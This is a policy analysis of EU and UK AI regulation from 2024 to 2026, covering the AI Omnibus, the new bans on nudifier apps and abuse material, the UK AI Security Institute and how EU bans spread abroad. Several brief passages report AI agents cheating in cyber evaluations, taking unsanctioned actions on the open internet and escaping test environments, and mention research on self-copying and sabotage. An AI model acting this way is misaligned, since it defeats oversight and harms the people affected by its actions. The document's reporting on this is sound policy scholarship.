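On 9 September 2024, four days after the EU signed the Framework Convention, Mario Draghi published a report that treated the AI Act as an obstacle to European innovation. Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank and prime minister of Italy, had written it at Ursula von der Leyen's request. Over the next two years the European Commission dropped one proposed AI law and persuaded legislators to delay a large part of the AI Act. But the legislators kept all eight of the Act's bans and added two.

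### Draghi's case against the rules

Draghi feared that Europe was falling too far behind to share in the economic benefits of AI. According to ANSA's (2024) report on his study, American companies received 61 per cent of global funding for AI start-ups, Chinese companies 17 per cent and EU companies 6 per cent.

Draghi objected to what he called a "precautionary approach", in which lawmakers set rules in advance for how companies operate, to prevent possible harm. One of his examples was the AI Act's extra duties for models above a computing threshold. He counted around 100 technology laws and more than 270 regulators, according to Tech Policy Press' *Draghi’s European Competitiveness Report*. He thought large companies, often from outside Europe, could afford to comply with such rules more easily than young European ones. He also wanted simpler data protection law and an end to its overlaps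 with the AI Act, according to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*.

Draghi's evidence against the AI Act was thin. The extra duties for large models would mostly have fallen on American companies. The Act had entered into force only in August 2024, so it could hardly have caused the funding gap, although investors may have anticipated its rules. His complaint about the combined burden of EU rules was stronger. More than half of Europe's small and medium-sized companies named regulatory obstacles and paperwork as their greatest challenge, as Lawfare noted in its analysis of the report.

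EU leaders accepted his diagnosis. At their November 2024 meeting in Budapest, they called for a "simplification revolution". According to the Council's press release on the AI Omnibus, the Commission proposed ten "omnibus" packages from February 2025 onward, each amending several existing laws at once.

### New money and a lost liability law

On 11 February 2025 the Commission gave up a proposed law on AI. The same day, at the Paris summit, where Britain refused to sign the declaration, von der Leyen launched InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI. Companies and investors had pledged about €150 billion, and she promised to add €50 billion. She earmarked €20 billion of the total for "gigafactories", computing centres big enough to train frontier models.

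In its work programme, adopted the same day, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive, which it had proposed in 2022 to make it easier to sue over harm involving AI. Claimants normally have to prove that somebody was at fault and that the fault caused the harm, which is difficult if they cannot inspect the system. Under the proposal, a court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system. If the claimant proved that the company was at fault and that the system's output had caused the damage, the court could also have presumed a link between the fault and the output, provided the link was reasonably likely. The company would then have had to disprove the link.

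The directive would have given companies a financial reason to be careful, even where regulators were not monitoring them. It would not have been a red line, because it prohibited nothing.

Victims still have other remedies. An EU directive on defective products, adopted in 2024, covers software, and member states must apply it from 9 December 2026. It provides compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for discrimination. A job applicant rejected by a biased recruitment tool would therefore have gained more from the withdrawn proposal.

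Some MEPs want the directive back. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a debate in October 2026 in which the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger, whose manufacturer has to pay if it explodes. She wanted a liability law that also covered the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right European People's Party, replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook and that parts of it did not yet apply. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyber-attacks on their own.

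### What the AI Omnibus changed

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral AI, asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act. A Commission spokesman said there would be no pause. At a September conference on his report, Draghi called for a pause of the high-risk rules, according to Markeviciute (2025). On 19 November the Commission proposed to delay those rules.

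The preamble to the Omnibus gives practical reasons for delaying the high-risk rules. The technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were late, and so were the national authorities meant to supervise them. The Commission had proposed to start the rules once the standards were ready, with a final deadline. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead, so that companies would know when to comply.

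| Rule | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as recruitment and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems on the market before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| National "sandboxes", in which companies test AI under supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

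The delay may permanently exempt some systems from the high-risk duties. These duties do not apply to a system already on the market when they start, unless its design later changes significantly. A company that launches a recruitment tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same version to private employers for years without meeting the duties. Under the old timetable, it would have had to launch the tool before August 2026. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

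Legislators also eased some obligations. They removed machinery from the direct scope of the high-risk rules and told the Commission to write equivalent requirements into machinery law. They narrowed the definition of a safety component, so that an AI feature that only makes a product more convenient does not count as high-risk. Some concessions for small companies now extend to medium-sized ones. ITIF's *Draghi’s Competitiveness Report Shows Why the EU Needs a Pro-Innovation Approach* (2024) had gone further, arguing that any rule too onerous for small firms should also be dropped for large ones.

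The amendments to the Act weakened one obligation already in force. Since February 2025, companies had been required to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. They must now support such learning but need not guarantee any particular level of understanding. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the amended Act, says that nothing already in force was rolled back, which is accurate apart from this change.

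Legislators did not change the eight original bans, and their only change to Chapter V was to the procedure for approving codes of practice. They also strengthened the AI Office, which now generally supervises both a company's general-purpose model and the AI systems the company builds on it. The office can inspect the company's premises in the EU and impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover.

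### The ban on "nudifier" apps

The Commission's proposal of November 2025 contained no new bans. Around the turn of the year, users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs, including children, and the images spread widely. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* links the new ban to this scandal. Member states' governments added a ban to their negotiating position, according to Hyperight's *EU AI Act Update*, and Parliament wanted one too.

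The Omnibus added two prohibitions to Article 5. One covers realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity, made without that person's explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material. Users break the law only if they set out to produce either kind of content. Providers may not sell a system designed to produce it. They also may not sell a system made for other purposes if it foreseeably and repeatedly produces such content without significant technical changes and they have not taken reasonable and adequate steps to prevent this.

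An app advertised as undressing anybody in a photograph is illegal, even if it filters out the worst cases. If a company sells a general image generator that will undress a colleague in a photograph when a user simply asks, it must train the system to refuse, filter its output or find some other adequate safeguard. If it does so and corrects the loopholes that people report, it can keep selling the generator even though a determined user may occasionally get round the safeguards, but that user would still be breaking the law.

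The ban on intimate images does not cover cartoons or changes such as brightening an existing picture. The ban on child abuse material has exceptions for criminal investigations and safety tests where national law allows them. Companies that break either ban risk the Act's highest fines (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

This rule is a red line for the undressing app but closer to a managed risk for the general image generator, because adequate safeguards make the generator's sale lawful. The preamble says that developers may still build the technical capability. But legislators found a way to judge a general-purpose system by what it readily does, whatever its maker intended. They could draft a rule on self-copying in the same way, forbidding the release of a model that foreseeably copies itself without permission unless safeguards reliably prevent it.

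### The votes

Parliament's two lead committees approved the deal by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026). The full Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Council gave final approval on 29 June.

HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* breaks down the vote in the full Parliament. The European People's Party voted for the law almost unanimously, and most Socialists and liberals also supported it. Of the 46 Greens who took part, 35 voted in favour, despite their party's criticism of deregulation. The Left mostly voted against. Three groups to the right of the European People's Party accounted for 135 of the abstentions. Among French members, 57 of 73 abstained, including most Socialists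 and liberals, according to Electron Libre's *AI Omnibus*.

The final vote covered the delays and the new bans together, so it does not measure support for either one separately. The two MEPs who steered the law through Parliament presented it differently. In Parliament's press release, Kokalari says "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act". Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal, emphasises the ban and says the law preserves the Act's architecture.

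### Whether competitiveness weakened the appetite for limits

The European Commission and legislators kept and extended the bans on certain uses of AI, delayed the duties for high-risk systems, and dropped the proposed liability directive. The competitiveness campaign therefore made them less willing to impose rules that cost many companies money, but had no visible effect on the bans.

That is weaker evidence of commitment to red lines than it seems, because the bans barely affect most European companies. Few of them want to score citizens or sell undressing apps, whereas thousands use software to sort job applications. Nobody has yet tested whether the EU would ban a product that its own industry profits from. The delay also leaves practices the bans don't cover, such as police searches of recorded footage, without the high-risk safeguards for longer.

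Kokalari and the companies that sought a pause argue that Europe cannot influence a technology it does not build, and that engineers will leave if the rules are too complicated. They can add that it makes little sense to enforce duties before the standards exist. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that tracks lobbying, regards the simplification programme as deregulation in the interests of large technology companies. The Greens argue that liability does not prevent innovation in other industries. The missing standards are a good argument for some delay, but not for exempting every system launched in the meantime until its design changes. They also do not explain why the Commission withdrew the liability directive, which did not depend on them in the same way.

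### Governments, Washington or industry

Resistance in the Council best explains the withdrawal of the liability directive. The Commission's official reason was that it foresaw no agreement on the text. That reason also suited a Commission that wanted fewer rules. Axel Voss, the centre-right MEP in charge of the file, opposed the withdrawal. Council resistance explains much less about the Omnibus, since the governments supported both the delay and the new ban.

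The Omnibus does not appear to have been mainly a concession to Washington, although American pressure was public. At the Paris summit, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. Van Sparrentak has since urged the Commission to "stop scrapping rules to please" President Trump. But Draghi's report and the Budapest declaration both came before Trump returned to office in January 2025. A concession would probably also have weakened Chapter V, which applies mostly to American developers. Legislators left that chapter almost intact and gave the AI Office more power over the same companies' products. Washington may have discouraged the Commission from proposing further rules, but that would be hard to document.

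Industry lobbying fits the high-risk delay better. Companies asked for a pause in July 2025, and the Commission, after first refusing, proposed one four months later. The machinery exemption also met a specific industrial demand, and Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* records that disputes over product-safety law held up the deal in April 2026. Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl estimated in October 2025 that the technology industry was spending €151 million a year on lobbying the EU, up from €113 million in 2023. Spending does not prove influence, and the late standards would have created pressure for a delay even without lobbying. Companies most likely obtained a longer and more generous delay than the practical problems required.

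### The Dublin meeting and the price of catching up

EU leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI in Dublin on 13 November 2026. *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they were briefed by Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral AI, and Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI. The article describes the gigafactory plan as stalling.

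Von der Leyen said that Europe was planning seven gigafactories and expected to mobilise around €30 billion for them. She estimated that Europe's wider ambitions for technological independence would need at least €500 billion, as Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports. The money would pay for computing power and European frontier models, among other things, and would come from private investors and the EU's next long-term budget, according to trend's *EU braucht 500 Milliarden Euro für KI-Wettbewerb* (2026). The leaders did not commit to spending that amount. Von der Leyen promised a financing proposal for their next meeting.

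The leaders also discussed safety. António Costa, who chairs the European Council, stressed supervision and international cooperation, and said the leaders would return to the subject in February 2027. In September, von der Leyen had backed slowing frontier AI development. Two months later, she asked for money to build European frontier models.

If that investment succeeds, more European companies will pass the AI Act's computing threshold. The EU would then have more influence over how developers build frontier models, but its governments would also have more companies to protect from strict limits, as France and Germany protected theirs in 2023.

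## Britain renames its institute and puts security first, February 2025 to October 2026

The EU, the African Union and sixty national governments, including China's, signed the closing declaration of the Paris summit on 11 February 2025, according to Law Gazette. Britain and the United States did not. Three days later Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government elected the previous July, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute.

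### Why Britain did not sign in Paris

The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports that the declaration promised an "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" approach to AI. According to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025), Downing Street thought the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not do enough to address "harder questions" about national security. The minister Twycross (2025) repeated both objections that July in a letter to a member of the House of Lords. She added that Britain had agreed with much of the declaration and had signed separate agreements at the summit on sustainability and cybersecurity.

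On this account, Britain wanted a tougher text, whereas Vice President Vance warned in his Paris speech against too much regulation. Law Gazette concluded that the two countries had declined to sign "apparently for contrary reasons". A spokesman for the prime minister said, "This isn't about the US."

The fact-checking charity Full Fact criticised Britain's refusal to sign the Paris declaration in *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025). The law firm Pinsent Masons suggested that the refusal might be more a signal to markets and trade partners than a major shift in policy. Neither the spokesman nor Twycross said what commitment on national security would have been enough, so the official explanation is hard to test. The declaration contained no red lines, so Britain did not reject one by refusing to sign.

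### A new name and a narrower list of risks

Kyle made the announcement at the Munich Security Conference. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists the risks the institute would now concentrate on: chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. Crime was the main addition. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, and one of its first subjects was stopping abusers using AI to make sexual abuse images of children.

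The institute would now "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle (2025) explained in a letter to the chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that other parts of his department dealt with bias, for instance through a scheme that funds ways of reducing discrimination by AI systems. He had also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed", which meant Chinese models as well as American ones.

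Kyle said the institute's work "won't change". In a statement to both Houses, published as *AI Security Institute* (UK Parliament, 2025), he said the new name better described the team's long-standing priorities. That was only partly true, since the institute's early programme had included AI's harmful effects on society. Kyle kept loss of control on the agenda in the same statement, citing the international scientific report chaired by Yoshua Bengio to warn that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them.

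### What a security remit does to a red line

Security officials usually start by asking who might attack, with what tools, and how to make the attack fail. If a new model can find flaws in software, they want to know how good it is, how soon criminals will have something similar, and which systems to repair first. They may also want the model for their own side, because defenders can use it to find flaws too.

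On this view, a ban on a dangerous capability looks unattractive because it would deprive defenders of the tool without binding hostile states or criminal gangs. The sensible response is to measure the capability and prepare for it, while using the criminal law to prohibit people from misusing AI.

Security has also been a reason for some of the firmest prohibitions in international law, including those on chemical and biological weapons. Focusing on hostile people works less well for the risk that Kyle took from Bengio's report, because if a model itself evades its developer's control, there may be no such person to deter or prosecute. A rule would then most obviously target the model's behaviour and the company that built it. Britain's security remit therefore left room for a limit on model behaviour, although nobody in government proposed one in 2025.

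### Testing Claude Mythos

The institute's best-known test under its new name was of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and considered too powerful for general release. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test.

In the first, the model had to break into small target systems and retrieve a hidden piece of data, known as a flag. No model could complete any of the expert-level tasks before April 2025. Mythos succeeded at them 73 per cent of the time.

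Each of those tasks tests a separate skill, while a real attack combines many steps. The institute had therefore built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", in which an attacker needs 32 steps to get from reconnaissance to full control. It estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them. Mythos took over the whole network in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos failed on a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which imitates an industrial control system. A month later, a newer version of Mythos solved the first simulation in six of ten attempts and the second in three of ten, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026).

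The testers had told the model to attack and given it access to the network. The simulated company had no staff defending it, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack at least small, poorly defended businesses by itself, but would not say whether it could break into a well-defended one.

The results also depended on how much computing the testers allowed. They stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens, and the model was still improving as it approached that limit. A law that used such a test to ban the release of models that can take over a network would have to specify the network, the token limit and the number of successes that count. Otherwise a company could pass by setting a low limit. Cheating by models complicates such tests further, and in July 2026 the institute reported it in every one of its cyber evaluations, according to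 AISI's list of publications.

The institute did not say whether Anthropic should release Mythos. It advised organisations to install security updates, control access to their systems and keep proper logs. This advice was useful, and it left potential victims to do the adapting. The institute's other findings help to explain why. By July 2026, two models with openly published weights matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier, whereas the gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If one company withholds a model with a dangerous ability, others may soon publish a model with the same ability for anyone to download, so withholding it gives defenders more time to prepare but does not protect them permanently.

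AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) discloses that in July 2026 AI agents in one of the institute's cyber evaluations took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the open internet.

### Common methods without common limits

That same month Britain's institute met its foreign counterparts in Seoul. Their network, founded in 2024, does not include China. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In December 2025 the network had dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

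The Seoul meeting coincided with the network's first guidance on best practice, which AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises. Under the guidance, independent evaluators should define what they want to find out, choose suitable tests, run them so that others can compare the results, and try hard to bring out a model's full ability.

Such guidance could one day help inspectors enforce a red line, since two countries that measure self-copying differently cannot apply the same ban. But it covers how to test, not what governments should do with the results. France's institute raised this problem in an accompanying paper, and advised evaluators with limited resources to establish first which decision a test will inform and which results would change the next step.

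### A turn towards Washington, or more of the same

The legal scholar Rachovitsa argues in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* that Britain took a "sharp turn" in 2025 to align itself with American priorities. Neither Britain nor the United States signed the Paris declaration. Britain then renamed its institute, and in June the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Rachovitsa adds that the British institute replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" in its public materials and removed references to "unequal outcomes". The two governments also proposed a new name for the international network, but other members at first rejected the name.

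She thinks both institutes now study only security risks, and that the change leaves a serious gap in research on other harms.

The British institute also studies risks that can arise without a hostile user, contrary to the claim that it studies only security in her sense, which is protection against outside threats. In spring 2025 it released RepliBench, a set of tests for whether AI systems can copy themselves without human help. In 2026 it published a test of whether agents can break out of the closed environments that contain them, and studied whether models would sabotage safety research. It also runs the Alignment Project, a programme to make AI systems behave as people intend, which announced grants for 60 projects in February 2026 and had total funding of £27 million from several partners.

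The institute also continued some research on AI's effects on society. In December 2025 it published a large study in *Science* of how chatbots persuade people. It also examined whether chatbots misinform voters, why models flatter their users and how much more productive AI makes office workers. AISI lists no post devoted to bias after the renaming, but it lists none from the year before either.

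Rachovitsa is more convincing on language and diplomacy. A minister who tells scientists that their work does not concern discrimination narrows what they can easily propose, even if few of them were working on it. The timing also suited a Trump administration hostile to such research. But Britain renamed its institute almost four months before the Americans renamed theirs, and it continued to co-lead the network's joint tests after the Americans stopped taking part. Nothing public shows that Washington asked for the change. The British government probably expected it to please the Americans and do little harm, because the research that mattered most to ministers could continue.

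For red lines, the continuity matters more than the name, because a ban on self-copying, escape or sabotage would depend on tests like these.

### A promised law and the bans that came first

Labour's 2024 election manifesto made two promises on AI safety: binding regulation for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, and a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or videos of real people. Britain now bans the creation of these deepfakes but has no binding regulation for those companies.

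In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its programme, the government said only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for the most powerful models, and it listed no AI bill. A year later Twycross wrote that the government was "clear in our ambition to bring forward AI legislation", but that the law had to encourage innovation, keep burdens on business low and fit "within a broader global approach to AI security". The last condition gave ministers a reason to wait for other countries, above all the United States, where most of the companies are based. In November 2026 a Commons committee confirmed that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI.

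Britain moved faster on criminal law. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to create or request a fake intimate image of an adult without their consent. Ministers brought the offence into force in early 2026, after the scandal over the chatbot Grok. It is a simple use ban that applies to the person who makes the image, whatever software they use.

The Crime and Policing Act 2026 goes further by forbidding a tool. Ministers had announced in February 2025 that they would outlaw AI tools optimised to make images of child sexual abuse. The Act makes it a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply an image generator made or adapted for that purpose, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. Someone who retrains an ordinary image model on abuse images commits the offence by having the retrained model on their computer, even if they never produce a picture with it. The offence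 does not cover possession of the original model, although that model might produce such images if someone got round its safeguards.

This prohibition does well on the yardstick. It names a forbidden act, makes no allowance for benefits, applies throughout the country and carries a prison sentence. Police can check compliance by examining a seized computer, though they first need a reason to seize it. In one respect it is stricter than the EU's new ban on the same material, which covers selling, supplying and using a system but not possessing one.

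Britain's refusal to write blanket rules for AI, announced in the 2023 White Paper, therefore had limits. British governments were willing to ban a use of AI outright when the harm was obvious, the offender was an individual and no legitimate industry wanted the product. A frontier AI law would meet none of these conditions, because it would address harms that mostly have not happened yet and target companies whose investment and cooperation ministers wanted. On the day of the renaming, Kyle also announced a partnership with Anthropic to explore the use of AI in public services.

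### The measures of October 2026

By autumn 2026 AI agents had escaped from tests at two leading companies, and the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, was attending cabinet. On 12 October he spoke at Imperial College London, and the government published a set of measures the same day.

The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reported that two pilot schemes had used frontier AI to find and fix more than 1,000 possible weaknesses in government computer systems, and that ministers would extend the schemes. The National Cyber Security Centre and AISI were working out how to respond to a major incident involving AI agents. Such an incident could spread faster and further than the emergencies governments usually plan for. The government also promised to support AI verification, which means checking companies' claims about how they build and test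 their systems, but left the details for later.

The measures with the most legal potential concerned the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is meant to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities. Ministers would "explore" using the bill and related rules to deal with AI risks, including the risk that autonomous systems evade human oversight. They would also look at how organisations could identify and report serious incidents and near misses. Compulsory reporting would give the state information that companies now provide only voluntarily, but it would not forbid any behaviour. A bill designed for essential services is also poorly suited to imposing duties on the American laboratories that train frontier models.

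In his speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) compared the institute to the factory inspectorate of 1833. Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in the mills, he said, but they had achieved little because the state could not enforce them. The inspectorate began with four people responsible for thousands of mills. The institute has "over a hundred" technical experts, up from just over 30 in May 2024.

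The comparison supports his point that laws need capable institutions behind them, but it also weakens his argument. The Factory Act gave the inspectors of 1833 a right to enter mills, and they had rules to enforce there, while AISI has neither a right of entry nor rules to enforce.

Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and told AI companies, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." This was the closest a British minister had come to stating a limit on frontier models. It was still an appeal, similar to what the companies had promised at Seoul.

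### Whether an institute without powers is enough

The weakness of voluntary access had become plain a few weeks earlier. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until American agencies had reviewed them. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reported that officials made the request to ensure American systems were secure before partners received them. According to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026), it was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

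The Trump administration dropped the request in October, as The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reports, citing the Telegraph. The interruption had lasted 17 days. The Cabinet Office announced on 12 October that the institute was testing the latest models, after work with their developers and the American government.

Two parliamentary committees wanted more than voluntary cooperation. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new law and an oversight body "with teeth" that would cover the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praised the institute's work as invaluable but identified ten gaps in the arrangements around it. For example, Britain had not defined which harms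 and levels of risk were unacceptable, and it had no statutory power to examine a model or halt its release. Voluntary cooperation also did not guarantee that anyone would act if the institute and a company disagreed about whether a model was safe.

In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) drew a different lesson from the September episode. They credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released and with attracting talented people to government on lower pay. But they want it to rely less on early access because it can no longer take that access for granted. It could help British testing firms grow, and it could do research on verification as an honest broker that belongs to neither AI superpower. Other countries might well trust a British test more if it came from researchers with no enforcement powers.

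A legal right of access might not have solved the problem in September. OpenAI and Anthropic would have faced a demand from London and a contrary request from Washington, and most of their staff, computers and customers are outside Britain. Parliament could more easily enforce a rule that no company may sell a frontier model in Britain until the institute has tested it. The companies would then have had to choose between satisfying the White House and launching in Britain on time. The rule would do little about models whose weights anyone can download from abroad, a problem the committee also recognised.

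The committee rightly puts the definition of unacceptable harms first on its list. Powers to gain access and to stop a release would strengthen the institute or a new regulator, but officials would still need a standard for using them. Without one, Britain would be in much the same position as the European Commission, which can recall a model but has never said what would make it do so. The institute's directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November, and the government called for an international line the next day.

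## How the EU promotes its bans abroad, and who has copied them

Unlike Britain, the EU had a general list of banned AI uses, and its leaders expected other countries to follow it. When negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, Thierry Breton, then commissioner for the internal market, spoke of the EU's "role as global standard setter", Truthout reported.

A European ban can spread in three ways. Foreign companies may change their products everywhere to keep their European customers, foreign legislatures may copy the ban into their own law, or EU diplomats may win matching language in international documents. Copying by legislatures has spread bans the most so far. Market pressure does little to spread them, and EU diplomats have seldom asked for them in international documents.

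### Why the European market spreads few bans

The EU's confidence comes largely from its data protection law of 2018, which many companies applied worldwide and many governments imitated. In a paper for an Indian think tank, *The European Union A.I. Act 2024*, Yadav (2025) thought the AI Act could become a similar template. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this spread of EU rules abroad the "Brussels effect". It depends on the EU market being too big for companies to leave, and on one version of a product being cheaper to make than two.

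Europe meets the condition of market size. In May 2025, Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said the EU was the "biggest external market" for American technology companies and that Instagram had more users in Europe than in the United States, according to an AFP report in Digital Journal. Axios' *Inside Europe's AI playbook* (2026) notes that AI companies often have to change what they offer to operate in the EU.

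Bans usually fail the other condition, because a company can often comply in one market without changing its product elsewhere. A developer that tests a model for the AI Office can use the results in every market, but a company that sells call-centre software can switch off emotion analysis for customers in Spain and leave it running in Texas at almost no cost. In January 2026, during the scandal over its chatbot Grok, X stopped all users from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes, but it blocked the generation of such images only in countries where they were illegal.

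A company can also withhold a whole product from the EU, even a mass-market one. In June 2026, in a dispute over competition law, Apple was keeping a new AI version of its assistant Siri out of the EU. Axios' *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (2026) quotes Virkkunen as saying that this was Apple's "own decision" and that nothing in the EU's Digital Markets Act prevented a launch.

Some organisations that use practices banned by the EU have no European business to lose. A city government in Asia that scores its residents sells nothing in the EU, and a foreign police force answers only to its own authorities.

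Market pressure might work better for a limit on model behaviour. A company can filter a frontier model's answers for European users, but training a second model that cannot copy itself would be very expensive. If the EU banned the release of models that can copy themselves, the company would have to change the model for everyone or keep it out of Europe. But the EU's existing bans mainly cover practices that companies can easily stop in one region and continue in another.

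### What EU diplomats have asked for

The firmest language is in the Hiroshima process's guiding principles, which the G7 group of rich democracies published in October 2023. The EU takes part in the G7 alongside the group's seven member countries. In the passage that Randolph and Rotenberg quote, organisations "should not develop or deploy" advanced AI in ways that undermine democratic values, facilitate terrorism, or pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights.

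This red-line wording names broad harms but no specific practice, so a company could sell emotion recognition to schools and argue that the risk was not "substantial". The principles are also voluntary. They therefore fall well short of Article 5 of the AI Act, even though the Commission was negotiating the Act's bans at the time.

On model behaviour, by contrast, the EU took its wording from an international text. The G7's code of conduct for developers, published with the principles, lists models that copy themselves among the risks to examine. Recital 110 of the AI Act later used almost the same words and attributed them to "international approaches", but neither text prohibits the behaviour.

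A United Nations resolution that the United States led in March 2024 went a little further by calling on states to stop using AI systems that are "impossible to operate in compliance with international human rights law". Like the Framework Convention, it leaves each government to decide which systems those are.

The EU demands less in its bilateral agreements. Its digital partnerships with Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Canada commit both sides to cooperate on trustworthy or human-centred AI but do not require either to ban any use of AI. Its digital trade agreements are mostly about data flows, consumer protection and legal certainty for companies. It finished negotiating one with South Korea in March 2025 and signed another with Singapore that May. Trade agreements are poorly suited to bans because their main purpose is to open markets. The EU generally uses them to protect its own freedom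 to regulate.

The European Commission and the High Representative set out the EU's overall aims in June 2025 in a joint paper, *An International Digital Strategy for the European Union*. In it, they promise to promote "trustworthy AI" and good AI governance worldwide. The paper names no AI practice that other countries should prohibit. It discusses the EU's laws on online platforms, data protection and product cybersecurity by name, but never mentions the AI Act.

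The strategy's priorities help to explain the omission. The first of its three objectives is to make European technology companies more competitive, and the last is to shape global rules. The strategy cites Draghi's report on the EU's productivity gap with the United States. It proposes a "Tech Business Offer", in which EU institutions, national governments and export credit agencies would help European companies sell AI and other technology abroad. Officials trying to sell European software to a partner government have little reason to begin by telling it what it must stop doing.

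Membership talks are the exception, because a country that joins the EU must accept its law, including Article 5 of the AI Act. The EU expects candidates such as Ukraine, Moldova and the Western Balkan states to align their laws before they join, and the European Commission describes its trade agreements and growth plans with them as a basis for gradually joining the EU's digital market. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein follow most single-market law without being EU members, and the AI Act is meant to extend to them.

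In accession talks, the EU requires candidate countries to adopt all of its AI prohibitions. But it has this leverage only over countries that want to join, and none of them builds leading frontier models or runs the large surveillance systems that European legislators had in mind.

The laws that other countries have passed since 2024 give little support to the argument for the softer approach abroad. The argument is that partners that would refuse a list of bans may agree to talk about trustworthy AI, and that those talks may later influence their laws.

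### Which countries copied the list

Four legislatures that considered general AI laws after the EU reached very different results.

| Country | Status | Bans that resemble Article 5 | Main differences from the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Senate passed a bill in December 2024; still before the Chamber of Deputies in June 2026 | Manipulation, exploiting vulnerability, social scoring by the state, crime prediction, live facial recognition | Stricter on crime prediction, looser on police facial recognition; also bans autonomous weapons |
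| Kazakhstan | In force since January 2026 | Manipulation, exploiting vulnerability, social scoring, emotion recognition | Allows emotion recognition with consent or where another law permits it |
| Vietnam | In force since March 2026 | Harmful deception, exploiting vulnerable groups | No specific ban on social scoring; forbids people to disable human oversight |
| South Korea | In force since January 2026 | None | Relies on duties for "high-impact" AI |

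Brazil's bill is the closest to the European model. It sorts AI by risk and prohibits systems of "excessive risk", and Biometric Update's *As Brazil debates AI bill, calls for facial recognition bans emerge* describes the AI Act as the bill's inspiration. The Senate's text goes further than Article 5 of the Act on crime prediction. The EU bans crime prediction based "solely" on personal characteristics, but the Senate's text omits that qualification, so adding other evidence would not make a tool legal. The Senate also voted to ban systems that help to produce child sexual abuse material, about nineteen months before the EU legislated on it.

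Brazil's senators allowed police more uses of live facial recognition than the EU does. Their exceptions include recapturing fugitives and carrying out arrest warrants. Police in Brazil could therefore scan a festival crowd for everyone with an outstanding warrant, which the Commission's guidelines rule out in Europe. A coalition of Brazilian digital rights groups had asked for a complete ban on police use.

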